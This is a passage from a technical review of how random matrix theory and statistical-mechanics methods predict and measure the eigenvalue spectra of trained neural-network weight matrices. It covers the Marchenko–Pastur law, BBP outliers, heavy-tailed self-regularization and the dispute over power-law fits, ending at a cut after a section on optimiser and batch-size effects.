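# Predicting the weight spectra of trained neural networks: statistical-mechanics theories from single layers to deep models

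## Weight spectra and the physics used to predict them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of the examples.

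The weight spectrum of a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, is the set of M eigenvalues of X = WᵀW/N. (A matrix with more columns than rows can be transposed first, which doesn't change its singular values.) Each eigenvalue is a squared singular value of W divided by N, and each singular value is the factor by which W stretches one of M perpendicular input directions. A histogram of the eigenvalues shows how many directions the layer amplifies and how many it shrinks almost to zero.

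Researchers want to predict this histogram partly because they know its form before training. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, gives the spectrum of an untrained layer in closed form. Any clear departure from that form comes from training, so researchers can tell, without the training data, how far a layer has moved from random.

The other reason is a link to generalisation, how well a network does on examples it never trained on. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts that Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney examined the layers of many real networks before, during and after training, and argued that the weight matrices come to reflect the correlations in the data. In their account, heavy-tailed self-regularization, a well-trained layer has a few very large eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvalues falls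 off slowly with size, as a power law. *Random matrix theory and modern machine learning* (Mahoney, 2025) describes a strong correlation between such spectra and model performance.

A weight spectrum further from random does not always mean a better network, though. *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)* (2025) examines networks trained to solve Burgers' equation, a simplified equation of fluid flow. Most of each trained spectrum followed the random form, with some outliers. The larger departures came in the case without viscosity, which the network had failed to learn.

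### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose the entries of W are independent, with mean zero and the same finite variance σ². Let N and M grow together at a fixed ratio c = M/N. The histogram of the eigenvalues of X then settles onto a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law:

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ), for λ between λ₋ and λ₊

with edges at λ± = σ²(1 ± √(M/N))². Outside the edges the density is zero. Apart from the ratio c, the only thing about the matrix that matters is the variance of its entries.

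For N = 2000, M = 1000 and σ = 1, the edges lie at 0.086 and 2.914. The eigenvalues average 1, but the largest is about 34 times the smallest even though the matrix has no structure. The spread comes from chance overlaps between columns. Two random columns of length 2000 have a normalised overlap of only about 0.02, but a thousand columns make about half a million pairs, and in some directions the overlaps add up. If M stayed small while N grew, every eigenvalue would approach σ². Mahoney's lectures show that for σ = 1 the largest gap between an eigenvalue of X and 1 tends to c + 2√c, which is 1.914 here.

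A real layer has a finite size, so its largest eigenvalue is not exactly λ₊. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, collect the known results on how much it differs. The typical difference shrinks as N^(−2/3), and for the 2000 × 1000 example their formula gives a scale of about 0.014. An eigenvalue of 3.0 in such a matrix is above λ₊ by six times that scale, too far to be plausibly explained by chance.

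### Outliers and the BBP transition

The simplest model of what training adds is a single direction on top of the random start:

W/√N = noise + θuvᵀ

The noise entries are independent with variance 1/N, u and v are unit vectors with N and M components, and θ sets the strength of the signal. The signal alone would put one eigenvalue of X at θ². With the noise added, that eigenvalue changes abruptly from hidden to visible as θ increases.

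Baik and colleagues found this abrupt change in a related problem, random samples whose true covariance matrix has a few large eigenvalues, and the BBP transition takes its name from their initials. The version that weight matrices need, a rectangular noise matrix plus a signal, comes from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. If θ exceeds c^(1/4), the largest singular value of W/√N leaves the bulk and settles at

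√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ

If θ is smaller, the largest singular value stays at the edge, 1 + √c, as though the signal were absent. They also work out how closely the singular vectors that belong to the outlier match the true u and v. For c = 0.5 the threshold is 0.84, and the formulas give:

| Signal strength θ | Largest eigenvalue of X | Squared overlap with v | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|---|
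| 0.5 | 2.914 (the edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.000 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5.625 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 10.56 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

At θ = 1 the outlier is barely above the edge, and its singular vectors are mostly noise. At θ = 2 the outlier is easy to see, although the signal accounts for only 0.4% of the sum of squared weights in a 2000 × 1000 matrix. The signal changes a typical entry by about 6% of the size of the noise in that entry, which would barely show in a histogram of the entries. Noise also pushes the eigenvalue above the 4 that the signal would produce alone, so treating the plotted eigenvalue as θ² overestimates the signal.

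The threshold follows from the equation that fixes the outlier's position. Write S for the noise matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that an outlying singular value z has to satisfy

(1/M) Tr[z/(z² − SᵀS)] × (1/N) Tr[z/(z² − SSᵀ)] = 1/θ²

The left side depends only on the noise. It is largest at the edge of the bulk, where it equals 1/√c, and it decreases as z moves away. The equation therefore has no solution outside the bulk when 1/θ² exceeds 1/√c, which means θ is below the threshold c^(1/4). The left side stays finite at the edge because the Marchenko–Pastur density falls gradually to zero there. If the density dropped abruptly to zero instead, the threshold would be zero and every signal would produce an outlier.

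The formula applies to a trained layer only under three conditions. First, the number of signal directions must stay fixed as the matrix grows. If training adds signal in a number of directions proportional to the width, the bulk itself changes shape, and the right tool is rectangular free convolution, a rule for combining the spectra of two independent large matrices. Second, the signal must be independent of the noise. Gradient descent computes each update from the current weights, so a theory must justify this assumption. Third, the spectrum must have an edge for the signal to cross, and a spectrum with a power-law tail has none.

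### Gibbs distributions, free energy and order parameters

Both results take the matrix as given. A theory of trained spectra also has to supply the matrix, or at least its typical features, and for this physicists borrow from statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of a gas or a magnet from the joint behaviour of its many particles. The weights play the part of the particles and the training error E plays the part of the energy. The central object is the Gibbs distribution over all possible weight settings:

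P(W) = P₀(W) exp(−E(W)/T) / Z

Here P₀ is the distribution of the weights before training, T is the temperature, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At high temperature the distribution barely differs from P₀. As T approaches zero, it concentrates on the weight settings with the lowest error.

T means different things in different papers. In *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers*, it is an auxiliary parameter taken to zero at the end of the calculation to pick out the minimum of the error. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) treat training as a random process that settles into a Gibbs distribution, so T measures the randomness of training. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data.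 If the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance Δ, this posterior is a Gibbs distribution with energy equal to half the summed squared error and temperature Δ.

Ordinary SGD fits none of these exactly. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, match SGD's noise to an effective temperature, but they caution that this noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the weights and the data. SGD therefore need not settle into any Gibbs distribution. A theory that assumes a Gibbs distribution predicts the spectrum of a typical network drawn from it, but SGD may find an atypical network.

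The free energy is minus the logarithm of Z. Some authors multiply it by T, and Barbier and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign, the free entropy. The free energy is useful because one can split Z into groups of weight settings that share some property. Each group contributes its number of settings times the statistical weight of each, so a huge group of mediocre settings can outweigh a tiny group of excellent ones. In a very large system, one group outweighs all the others combined, and minimising the free energy finds it. The few numbers that label the groups are the order parameters.

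This only works in the large-size limit, where the number of weights and the number of examples P go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The answer then depends on that ratio and not on the chance details of a particular training set. Physicists call the training set quenched disorder because it is random but stays fixed while the weights vary.

Most of these theories also adopt the teacher–student setting, in which a student network learns from random inputs labelled by a teacher network with known weights. Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* gives a small example. The student is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, and it learns to tell which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. Its error is small after a few hundred examples, although there are about a million possible inputs.

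The natural order parameter here is the teacher–student overlap R, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If the inputs have no preferred direction, R alone determines the student's generalisation error, whatever the number of weights. The teacher and student disagree only on inputs that fall between their dividing planes, which are a fraction arccos(R)/π of all inputs, so an overlap of 0.9 gives a 14% error rate.

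### From a weight vector to a weight matrix

Engel and Van den Broeck call the perceptron the "hydrogen atom" of the field, and its theory shows both how the method works and why it does not give a spectrum. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) presents the calculation, which the physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced. A perceptron with N weights must memorise P random associations, each an input with a random label of +1 or −1. Only the direction of the weight vector w matters, so Gardner restricted it to the sphere w·w = N. The energy is the number of associations the perceptron gets wrong. At zero temperature, the Gibbs distribution is therefore uniform over all the weight vectors that get every association right, and each new association removes part of that region.

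The order parameter q is the typical overlap between two vectors in the region. It starts at 0, when they can point anywhere, and reaches 1 when the region has shrunk to a point. To find q one has to average the logarithm of Z over the random associations. The replica method does this by averaging the product of n copies of Z, the replicas, and then letting n go to zero. With α = P/N the result is a function of q alone:

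F(q) = α⟨ln ζ⟩ + ½[q/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q)]

Here ζ is the probability that a weight vector with overlap q gets one more association right, and the brackets average over a Gaussian random variable. The value of q is the one that minimizes F. F is the logarithm of the surviving fraction of the sphere, per weight, so its sign is opposite to the free energy's and it would normally be maximized, but the limit n → 0 exchanges maxima and minima. The first term falls as q grows, because similar vectors satisfy more associations together. The second rises, because fewer sets of vectors have a large overlap than a small one. Near q = 1 the first term behaves like −α/(4(1 − q)) and the second like 1/(2(1 − q)). They cancel at α = 2, and above that value q goes to 1, so a perceptron with N weights can store at most 2N random associations.

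The replica method is not a proof, and mathematicians have worked for decades to prove its results. According to *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (2026), Michel Talagrand proved the perceptron formula at sufficiently high temperature for a broad class of binary perceptron models. The same paper derives the limit for a family of continuous weights, provided that the order of two optimisations in the formula can be swapped.

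Seung and colleagues applied the same methods to student networks learning from a teacher network. They found that reducing the error of a large network by a finite amount requires a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. In networks with continuous weights and smooth responses, the error then falls as an inverse power law in the number of examples. In other networks, generalisation can jump from poor to perfect at a certain amount of data.

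None of this predicts a weight spectrum, because a perceptron's weights form a single column. With M = 1, X = w·w/N is one number, and Gardner's normalisation sets it to 1 before the calculation begins.

A two-layer network computes vᵀσ(Wx), where x is the input, W is a weight matrix with one row for each hidden unit, v is a vector of output weights and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) covers networks whose number of hidden units, K, is far smaller than the input size. Its order parameters are three K × K matrices: the overlaps between student and teacher, between two independently sampled students, and among the hidden units of one student. The last matrix is X if the weights are arranged so that each hidden unit is a column. The theory therefore gives eigenvalues of X, but only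 K of them, which is too few to form a bulk.

A bulk appears in the proportional limit, where the layer width grows in proportion to the input size and the Marchenko–Pastur law keeps a nonzero spread. The older method runs into trouble in this limit because the overlap matrices have infinitely many entries, so no short list of order parameters describes the system. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) instead tracks the distribution of the overlaps through its moments. The proportional limit also requires more data. If the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of weights, a matrix with both dimensions of order N needs on the order of N² examples. Barbier and colleagues study this regime.

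Theories of weight spectra differ in how much of the network they model. A single-layer theory describes one weight matrix at a time and treats the other layers as absent, fixed or independent. Theories of two-layer networks usually predict the spectrum of the weight matrix W, since the other layer's weights v form only a vector. A deep network has two or more hidden layers and so several weight matrices. Earlier layers affect each matrix's input and later layers affect its gradient, so the spectra depend on one another and a full theory has to solve for all of them together.

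### Predicting, fitting and using a spectrum

Papers on this subject often plot a smooth curve over a histogram of eigenvalues, and the same kind of plot can support very different claims. It helps to check whether the curve was calculated using the trained weights.

A prediction takes the data, the architecture and the training recipe as inputs and gives the spectrum that training should produce. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) attempts this. It starts from the Marchenko–Pastur law and derives a random differential equation for each singular value, assuming that the noise in SGD is equally strong in every direction. It then compares the results with small transformers and other networks during training. Its forecasts do not come from the recipe alone, because the method also uses a small amount of gradient information from the run. They still count as predictions because nothing is left to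 adjust when they are compared with the histogram, so a mismatch would prove them wrong.

To fit a spectrum, a researcher starts with the measured histogram, picks a family of curves, such as a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with unknown σ plus a power-law tail with unknown exponent, and chooses the parameter values that match best. A good match describes that layer compactly, but it doesn't explain how training produced the shape or predict what a different learning rate would have done. Each extra adjustable parameter also makes a good match easier to get.

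Using a spectrum means calculating something else from it. Mahoney wants to use spectra to determine how good a model is, whether changes made after training have damaged it, and whether longer training would help, ideally with little or no data. The semi-empirical theory in *SETOL* (2025) also takes this approach. It replaces the perceptron's teacher–student overlap with a matrix version and computes a quality score for a layer from its trained weights. A method like this can rank models well without explaining where the spectrum comes from, and a theory that predicts the spectrum exactly may not help determine which model is better.

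## Measuring the spectrum of a trained layer

Measuring the spectrum of a trained layer takes a few lines of code, but it requires several choices that can change how researchers describe the layer.

### From weights to eigenvalues

A fully connected layer stores its weights as a matrix. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, stores them in a four-dimensional array that researchers must flatten into a matrix before measuring its spectrum. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) keep the largest dimension as the rows and combine the other three into the columns. To check that flattening does not itself make a matrix look random, they flattened an array built from 100 diagonal random matrices. The result kept the statistics of independent singular values, which differ clearly from those of an ordinary random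 matrix.

Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads, and researchers often treat each head as its own matrix, which makes the matrices narrow. The smallest OLMo 2 language model has a hidden dimension of 2048 and 16 heads per layer, so each head's matrix has only 128 eigenvalues.

The next step is to compute the singular values, square them and divide by N. Thamm and colleagues skip the division, which changes the scale of the plot but not its shape. Squaring changes the exponent of a power law. If the density of the eigenvalues falls as λ^(−α), the density of the singular values falls as s^(−(2α−1)), so an eigenvalue exponent of 3 corresponds to a singular-value exponent of 5. Some papers instead report the exponent for the share of eigenvalues above λ, which is α − 1. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*,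 gives this conversion to avoid confusion with the usual statistical definition of a power law.

### Shuffling the entries

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes independent entries with finite variance. A trained layer can violate this assumption if a few weights are enormous or if weights of ordinary size form a pattern across rows and columns. Either can produce large eigenvalues.

In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) randomly permute all the entries of W and recompute the spectrum to find the source of its large eigenvalues. They repeat this 50 times at each checkpoint. Shuffling preserves the histogram and variance of the entries but destroys any pattern in their arrangement. Large eigenvalues that disappear therefore came from correlations between entries, while those that remain came from the entries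 themselves.

Prakash and Martin's main example is a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Before the network generalised, the spectrum of its shuffled first layer followed the Marchenko–Pastur law closely, with a largest gap of 0.012 between the measured and fitted cumulative distributions. After extremely long training, when test accuracy had collapsed, the gap was 0.304 and nine outliers remained after the shuffle. They call these outliers correlation traps and link them to overfitting.

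Shuffling also preserves the average of the entries, and a nonzero average is itself a rank-one signal. For a 2000 × 1000 matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1, the BBP threshold implies that an average of only 0.027 is enough to create an outlier. Subtracting the average is a useful check before drawing conclusions from an outlier that survives shuffling, and Prakash and Martin include it.

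### Finding the edge of the bulk

The edge of the bulk depends on the noise variance σ². The variance of all the entries overestimates σ² because it includes the outliers' contribution. For example, if a 2000 × 1000 matrix has noise of variance 1 plus 50 outlier eigenvalues that average 20, its entries have variance 1.95, which puts the edge at 5.7 instead of 2.9. Any outlier between those two values would be mistaken for bulk.

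Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, correct for this by computing the edge from the shuffled matrix, subtracting the contribution of every eigenvalue above that edge from the variance, and recomputing the edge. In the example, this gives 2.77, which is slightly too low but much closer.

σ can also be estimated from the part of the spectrum that outliers barely affect. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices based on Random Matrix Theory* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two versions of this approach. One sorts the singular values, discards the top and bottom 20%, and finds the σ for which the rest best match the Marchenko–Pastur quantiles. The other smooths the histogram and fits the whole curve by least squares. For the first layer of a small network trained on MNIST, the methods found 51 and 47 outliers among 1,024 singular values.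 For the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10, they found 226 and 260. The Marchenko–Pastur law fitted the CIFAR-10 spectra less well, so the count depended more on the method. With more than a fifth of the spectrum outside the bulk, the picture of a few signal directions on top of noise is also doubtful.

Thamm and colleagues fix the lower edge of the fit at the smallest observed singular value and let both the upper edge and σ vary. The extra free parameter estimates how much of the spectrum is still random, but it also lets the curve fit spectra that the true law would not fit.

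The edge of a finite random matrix also fluctuates, and the Tracy–Widom distribution describes how. Nishikawa and colleagues place the cutoff for outliers at

σ²[(1 + √c)² + t N^(−2/3) c^(−1/6) (1 + √c)^(4/3)]

where c = M/N and t is a percentile of the Tracy–Widom distribution. They choose t so that the largest eigenvalue of pure noise would exceed the cutoff 10% of the time, which makes t about 0.45. For the 2000 × 1000 matrix with σ = 1, this moves the cutoff from 2.914 to only 2.921. An error of 1% in σ² moves it by 0.029, over four times as much. So for a large layer the estimate of σ usually matters more than the Tracy–Widom correction.

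The analyst next counts the eigenvalues above the cutoff. A related measure, the Marchenko–Pastur soft rank, is λ₊ divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is near 1 for a random matrix and approaches 0 as the largest eigenvalue grows.

Layers of the same network can have very different spectra. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) shows two matrices from the image-recognition transformer ViT-B/16. The bulk accounts for 99.73% of the spectrum in one and 73% in the other, and the Marchenko–Pastur law fits the second badly. Averaging over layers can therefore hide most of the effect of training.

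### Fitting a power law to the tail

When a spectrum has no clear gap between its bulk and its outliers, researchers often fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues instead. The fit needs an exponent α and a starting point λ₀ above which the power law holds. The usual method comes from Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, and estimates both together:

1. Choose one of the eigenvalues as a candidate λ₀.
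2. Take the n eigenvalues above it and compute the most likely exponent, α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀).
3. Find the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these n eigenvalues and that of the fitted power law.
4. Repeat for every candidate, and keep the λ₀ with the smallest distance.

A low starting point λ₀ includes part of the bulk in the fit, so α describes the bulk as well as the tail, while a high λ₀ leaves few eigenvalues to fit.

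The formula gives an α for any list of positive numbers, including the spectrum of an untrained layer, so checking whether a spectrum follows a power law requires a separate test. Clauset and his co-authors recommend generating many artificial samples from the fitted power law and fitting each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of samples that match their own fitted power law less closely than the real data match theirs. A second test compares the power law with an alternative, usually the truncated power law λ^(−α)e^(−κλ), which falls off faster at the largest eigenvalues.

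### Heavy-tailed self-regularization

The heavy-tailed account of trained networks began with Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They examined pretrained image networks such as AlexNet and Inception, along with smaller networks that they trained themselves, and modelled each weight matrix as noise plus signal. From the spectra they drew up a list of "5+1" phases, in order of increasing departure from randomness:

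1. Random-like: the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.
2. Bleeding-out: a few eigenvalues spill just past the edge.
3. Bulk+Spikes: some outliers stand clearly apart from the bulk.
4. Bulk-decay: the edge of the bulk blurs and the Marchenko–Pastur fit gets worse.
5. Heavy-Tailed: a power law describes the tail, and no eigenvalue marks a boundary between noise and signal.
6. Rank-collapse, the "+1": one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate and most of the others fall to zero. Martin and Mahoney consider this a pathology that comes from too much regularization.

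Small and older networks, such as the digit recogniser LeNet5, reached only the Bulk+Spikes phase. Nearly every large modern network in the study was Heavy-Tailed. Changing the training settings, chiefly the batch size, also moved a small version of AlexNet through the phases.

Later work divides the heavy-tailed spectra by their exponent. For this it uses random matrices whose entries are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the density of an entry x falls as x^(−(μ+1)). A small μ means that extreme entries are common. *SETOL* matches the classes as follows:

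| Class | μ of the comparison matrix | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly heavy-tailed | above 4 | above 6 |
| Heavy-tailed | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Very heavy-tailed | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

For infinitely large matrices the idealised relation is α = μ/2 + 1, so μ = 3 gives α = 2.5. In simulations of finite matrices with μ between 2 and 4, the fitted α can be anywhere from 2 to 6, depending on the ratio of N to M. For μ above 4, the fitted α stops changing with μ. The class boundaries therefore come partly from simulation, and the same α can correspond to different values of μ in a square matrix and in a long thin one.

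According to *SETOL*, 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have an α between 2 and 6, and values below 2 are rare in the best open models. The broader evidence for power-law tails comes from tens of thousands of layers across thousands of pretrained models.

The Pareto matrices are only stand-ins for trained weight matrices, whose entries almost always follow a Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential with finite variance and few extreme values. A large matrix with independent Laplace entries would have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum with no heavy tail, so training must have created the tail by correlating the entries. The shuffling test supports this, since shuffling the entries of a well-behaved layer returns its spectrum to the Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

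### Are the tails really power laws?

Thamm and colleagues disagree that trained layers generally have power-law tails. They trained fully connected networks and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They also studied the larger networks AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, which others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

Thamm and colleagues first tested the bulk. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other, so very small gaps between them are rare. When the singular values are rescaled so that the average gap is 1, the gaps s between neighbours should follow Wigner's formula, (πs/2)exp(−πs²/4). They tested 22 layers and could not reject the formula for any of them at the 5% level. The number of singular values in a longer interval also fluctuated about as much as random matrix theory predicts.

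Thamm and colleagues also examined the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the components of each singular vector follow a bell curve. This was still true of most singular vectors in the trained layers, and the exceptions mainly belonged to the largest singular values. They conclude that most of a trained matrix remains random and that the learned information is contained in a few large singular values and their vectors.

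These results are compatible with a heavy tail. Stretching the columns of a random matrix by fixed factors can greatly change its histogram, but the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues will usually still follow Wigner's formula. A layer with random-looking statistics may also have learned something. Thamm and colleagues point out that a student network that perfectly copies a teacher with random weights will look random too. They also trained a network whose weights barely moved. The spectrum of its second hidden layer stayed almost exactly Marchenko–Pastur, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for a normally trained one. Subtracting the initial weights from the final ones made the learned directions visible, a method that works only if the initial weights have been kept.

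The real conflict is over the tail. Thamm and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which computes the local exponent at each point in the tail. A power law gives a flat line, and most of their plots had no flat stretch. They also ran the fitting procedure and tests described above on eight layers from four networks:

| Layer | Fitted α | p-value | Power law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 2 | 2.51 | 0.002 | rejected |
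| Small convolutional network, layer 2 | 2.14 | 0.96 | not rejected |
| AlexNet, dense layer 1 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, dense layer 2 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, dense layer 3 | 3.02 | 0.999 | not rejected |
| VGG19, dense layer 1 | 2.27 | 0.001 | rejected |
| VGG19, dense layer 2 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | rejected |
| VGG19, dense layer 3 | 2.07 | 0.059 | rejected: a truncated power law fits better |

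In a footnote to *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs suggest that Thamm and colleagues failed to find power laws because they did not estimate α and the starting point jointly. This may be a fair criticism of the Hill plots, but it does not explain the results in the table. Thamm and colleagues report a separately fitted starting point for every layer, and they used the Clauset method through the same software package, powerlaw, that *SETOL* uses.

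A better defence might be that the theory is about well-trained networks, and Thamm and colleagues' fully connected networks reached only about 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Martin and Mahoney had reported heavy tails in AlexNet and VGG19, among other networks. Nishikawa and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on the fully connected layers of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, and it also rejected the power law.

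All eight fitted exponents lie between 2 and 6, as Martin and Mahoney expect, so the two sides mostly agree on the values but disagree about what they mean. Thamm and colleagues accept that the tails are heavy but regard α as a heuristic for comparing spectra, not a real property of the tail. A heuristic is enough to rank models, but not to show that trained layers belong to the same class as heavy-tailed random matrices, because that claim depends on the form of the tail.

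### How a fit goes wrong

Estimating α and λ₀ jointly does not always give an unambiguous fit. *SETOL* shows this for the third fully connected layer of VGG19, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance plotted against λ₀ has two minima of nearly equal depth. One gives the fit that Martin and Hinrichs consider good, and the other gives a clearly different exponent. A small change in the weights could make the software switch between them, and α would jump although the spectrum had hardly changed. The plot makes this ambiguity visible, whereas it cannot be seen from the value of α alone.

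Short tails also make estimates of α unreliable. If the tail's starting point λ₀ is known, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. In a matrix with 128 eigenvalues, the top 10% contains only 13. An α of 3 would then have a standard error of 0.55, so values from about 1.9 to 4.1 would be plausible. Uncertainty about λ₀ adds to this error. Differences of a few tenths between attention heads can easily be noise.

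Fitting a pure power law to the VGG19 layer's truncated one gives α = 2.07, which describes only the intermediate eigenvalues. In Thamm and colleagues' Hill plot, the local exponent corresponds to an α of about 2 for those eigenvalues and about 3 for the largest. The mismatch matters because Martin and Hinrichs treat α = 2 as the mark of an ideal layer. *SETOL* acknowledges that truncated power laws sometimes fit better and attributes this to the finite size of the matrices.

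Finally, standard p-values assume independent data, but eigenvalues repel each other and so are spaced more evenly than independent draws. Prakash and Martin found that an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of a shuffled layer against the Marchenko–Pastur law gave p-values close to 1, and they recalibrated the test by simulating whole random matrices. The same effect probably makes the Clauset test too lenient, since its artificial samples are also independent. If so, Thamm and colleagues' rejections are stronger evidence than their p-values suggest, and a layer's passing the test is weaker evidence of a good fit.

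### Language models

Recent measurements on language models do not support a single law for all layers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise in attention matrices from the median squared singular value and counts everything above the resulting Marchenko–Pastur edge as signal. It calls this threshold approximate because trained transformer weights may have heavy tails.

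Borodin and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models with one billion parameters on 20 to 400 billion tokens to track how the spectra changed, and also examined released models with up to 32 billion parameters. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had begun to develop the power-law tail that Martin and Mahoney's account predicts. From 100 billion tokens onwards, these spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, and fit neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law. The larger models showed the same pattern.

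The feed-forward blocks, the fully connected layers between the attention layers, stayed closer to a power law, but even their fit got worse as training continued and the models improved. Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for a good model but not sufficient. Their evidence comes from one family of models and one optimiser.

They also tested whether the quality of a power-law fit shows which attention heads matter. After fine-tuning a model on mathematics, they restored its heads to their pre-fine-tuning weights one after another. Ordering the heads by their distance from a power law was about as informative as ordering them at random.

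Borodin and colleagues also took the models with extra mathematics training and replaced their singular values with those from before that training, while keeping the new singular vectors. Accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems did not change. The extra training had rotated the directions that the layers amplify but hardly changed the strength of the amplification, so comparing the spectra before and after would have revealed almost nothing about what the models learned.

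## How the training recipe changes the spectrum

Borodin and colleagues measured language models that were all trained with the same optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Other researchers have kept the architecture and data fixed and changed the optimiser, learning rate or batch size. Their final spectra range from an unchanged Marchenko–Pastur bulk to a heavy tail. A theory based only on the architecture and data would predict the same spectrum for all of these runs, so it must also include the training recipe.

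### Four recipes for one small network

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), Wang, Engel and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 synthetic examples. The labels came from a teacher that applied a smooth function to the input's projection onto a single direction β, plus a small quadratic term and some noise. Every run started from the same weights and used gradient descent on the full dataset, SGD, or Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately.

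| Optimiser | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Benchmark: linear approximation around the initial weights | – | – | 0.319 |

The learning rates look large because the network's formula divides by the square roots of the layer sizes, which makes the gradients small. The two networks with unchanged spectra did worse than the benchmark, which cannot learn new features.

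Wang and colleagues also prove that the bulk stays essentially unchanged when full-batch gradient descent trains only the first layer of a sufficiently wide network. The sum of the squared changes to all the weights then stays below a constant times the input dimension d, and the same bound holds for the sum of the squared changes in the singular values. This is too little to move a thousand singular values visibly but enough to move one out of the bulk, so the proof does not rule out outliers.

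Raising the learning rate of SGD on the same network and data did produce outliers. Up to a threshold, the largest eigenvalue stayed at the edge of the bulk and its singular vector had little overlap with β. Above the threshold, the eigenvalue separated from the bulk and the vector aligned with β. This looks like the BBP transition, with the learning rate acting as the signal strength.

A heavy tail improved generalisation only when its singular vectors covered the teacher's directions. When the teacher used five directions instead of one, the singular vectors for the 100 largest eigenvalues of the Adam-trained network covered those five directions well, and that network generalised better than those trained with SGD or gradient descent. Another network, trained with SGD, also ended with a heavy-tailed spectrum but did worse on test data than always predicting the average label.

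### Batch size

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, 2025) revisited Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment. They trained a similar small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and examined a fully connected layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 outputs. They used SGD with momentum, which adds up gradients from recent steps, and a little weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. They stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01 or after 200 epochs (passes through the data).

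| Batch size | Learning rate | Final spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.002 | close to Marchenko–Pastur |
| 800 | 0.0025 | eigenvalues begin to leave the bulk |
| 250 | 0.008 | many outliers, bulk still close to Marchenko–Pastur |
| 100 | 0.02 | heavier-tailed bulk |
| 50 | 0.04 | still heavier tail |
| 5 | 0.4 | many eigenvalues near zero |

For batch sizes 100 and 50, they fit the bulk with a family of curves that extends the Marchenko–Pastur law with an adjustable tail. They consider the network trained at batch size 5 over-regularised and say it learned the task less well.

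The experiment sets the learning rate to 2 divided by the batch size, so it does not isolate the effect of batch size. The usual estimate of SGD's effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. This ratio grows by a factor of 40,000 between the first and last rows of the table, whereas changing the batch size alone would have raised it by a factor of 200. The number of steps in each epoch also grows by a factor of 200. Noise, step size and the number of steps could each be responsible for part of the change from random to heavy-tailed to rank-deficient spectra.

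### What each optimiser does to the singular values

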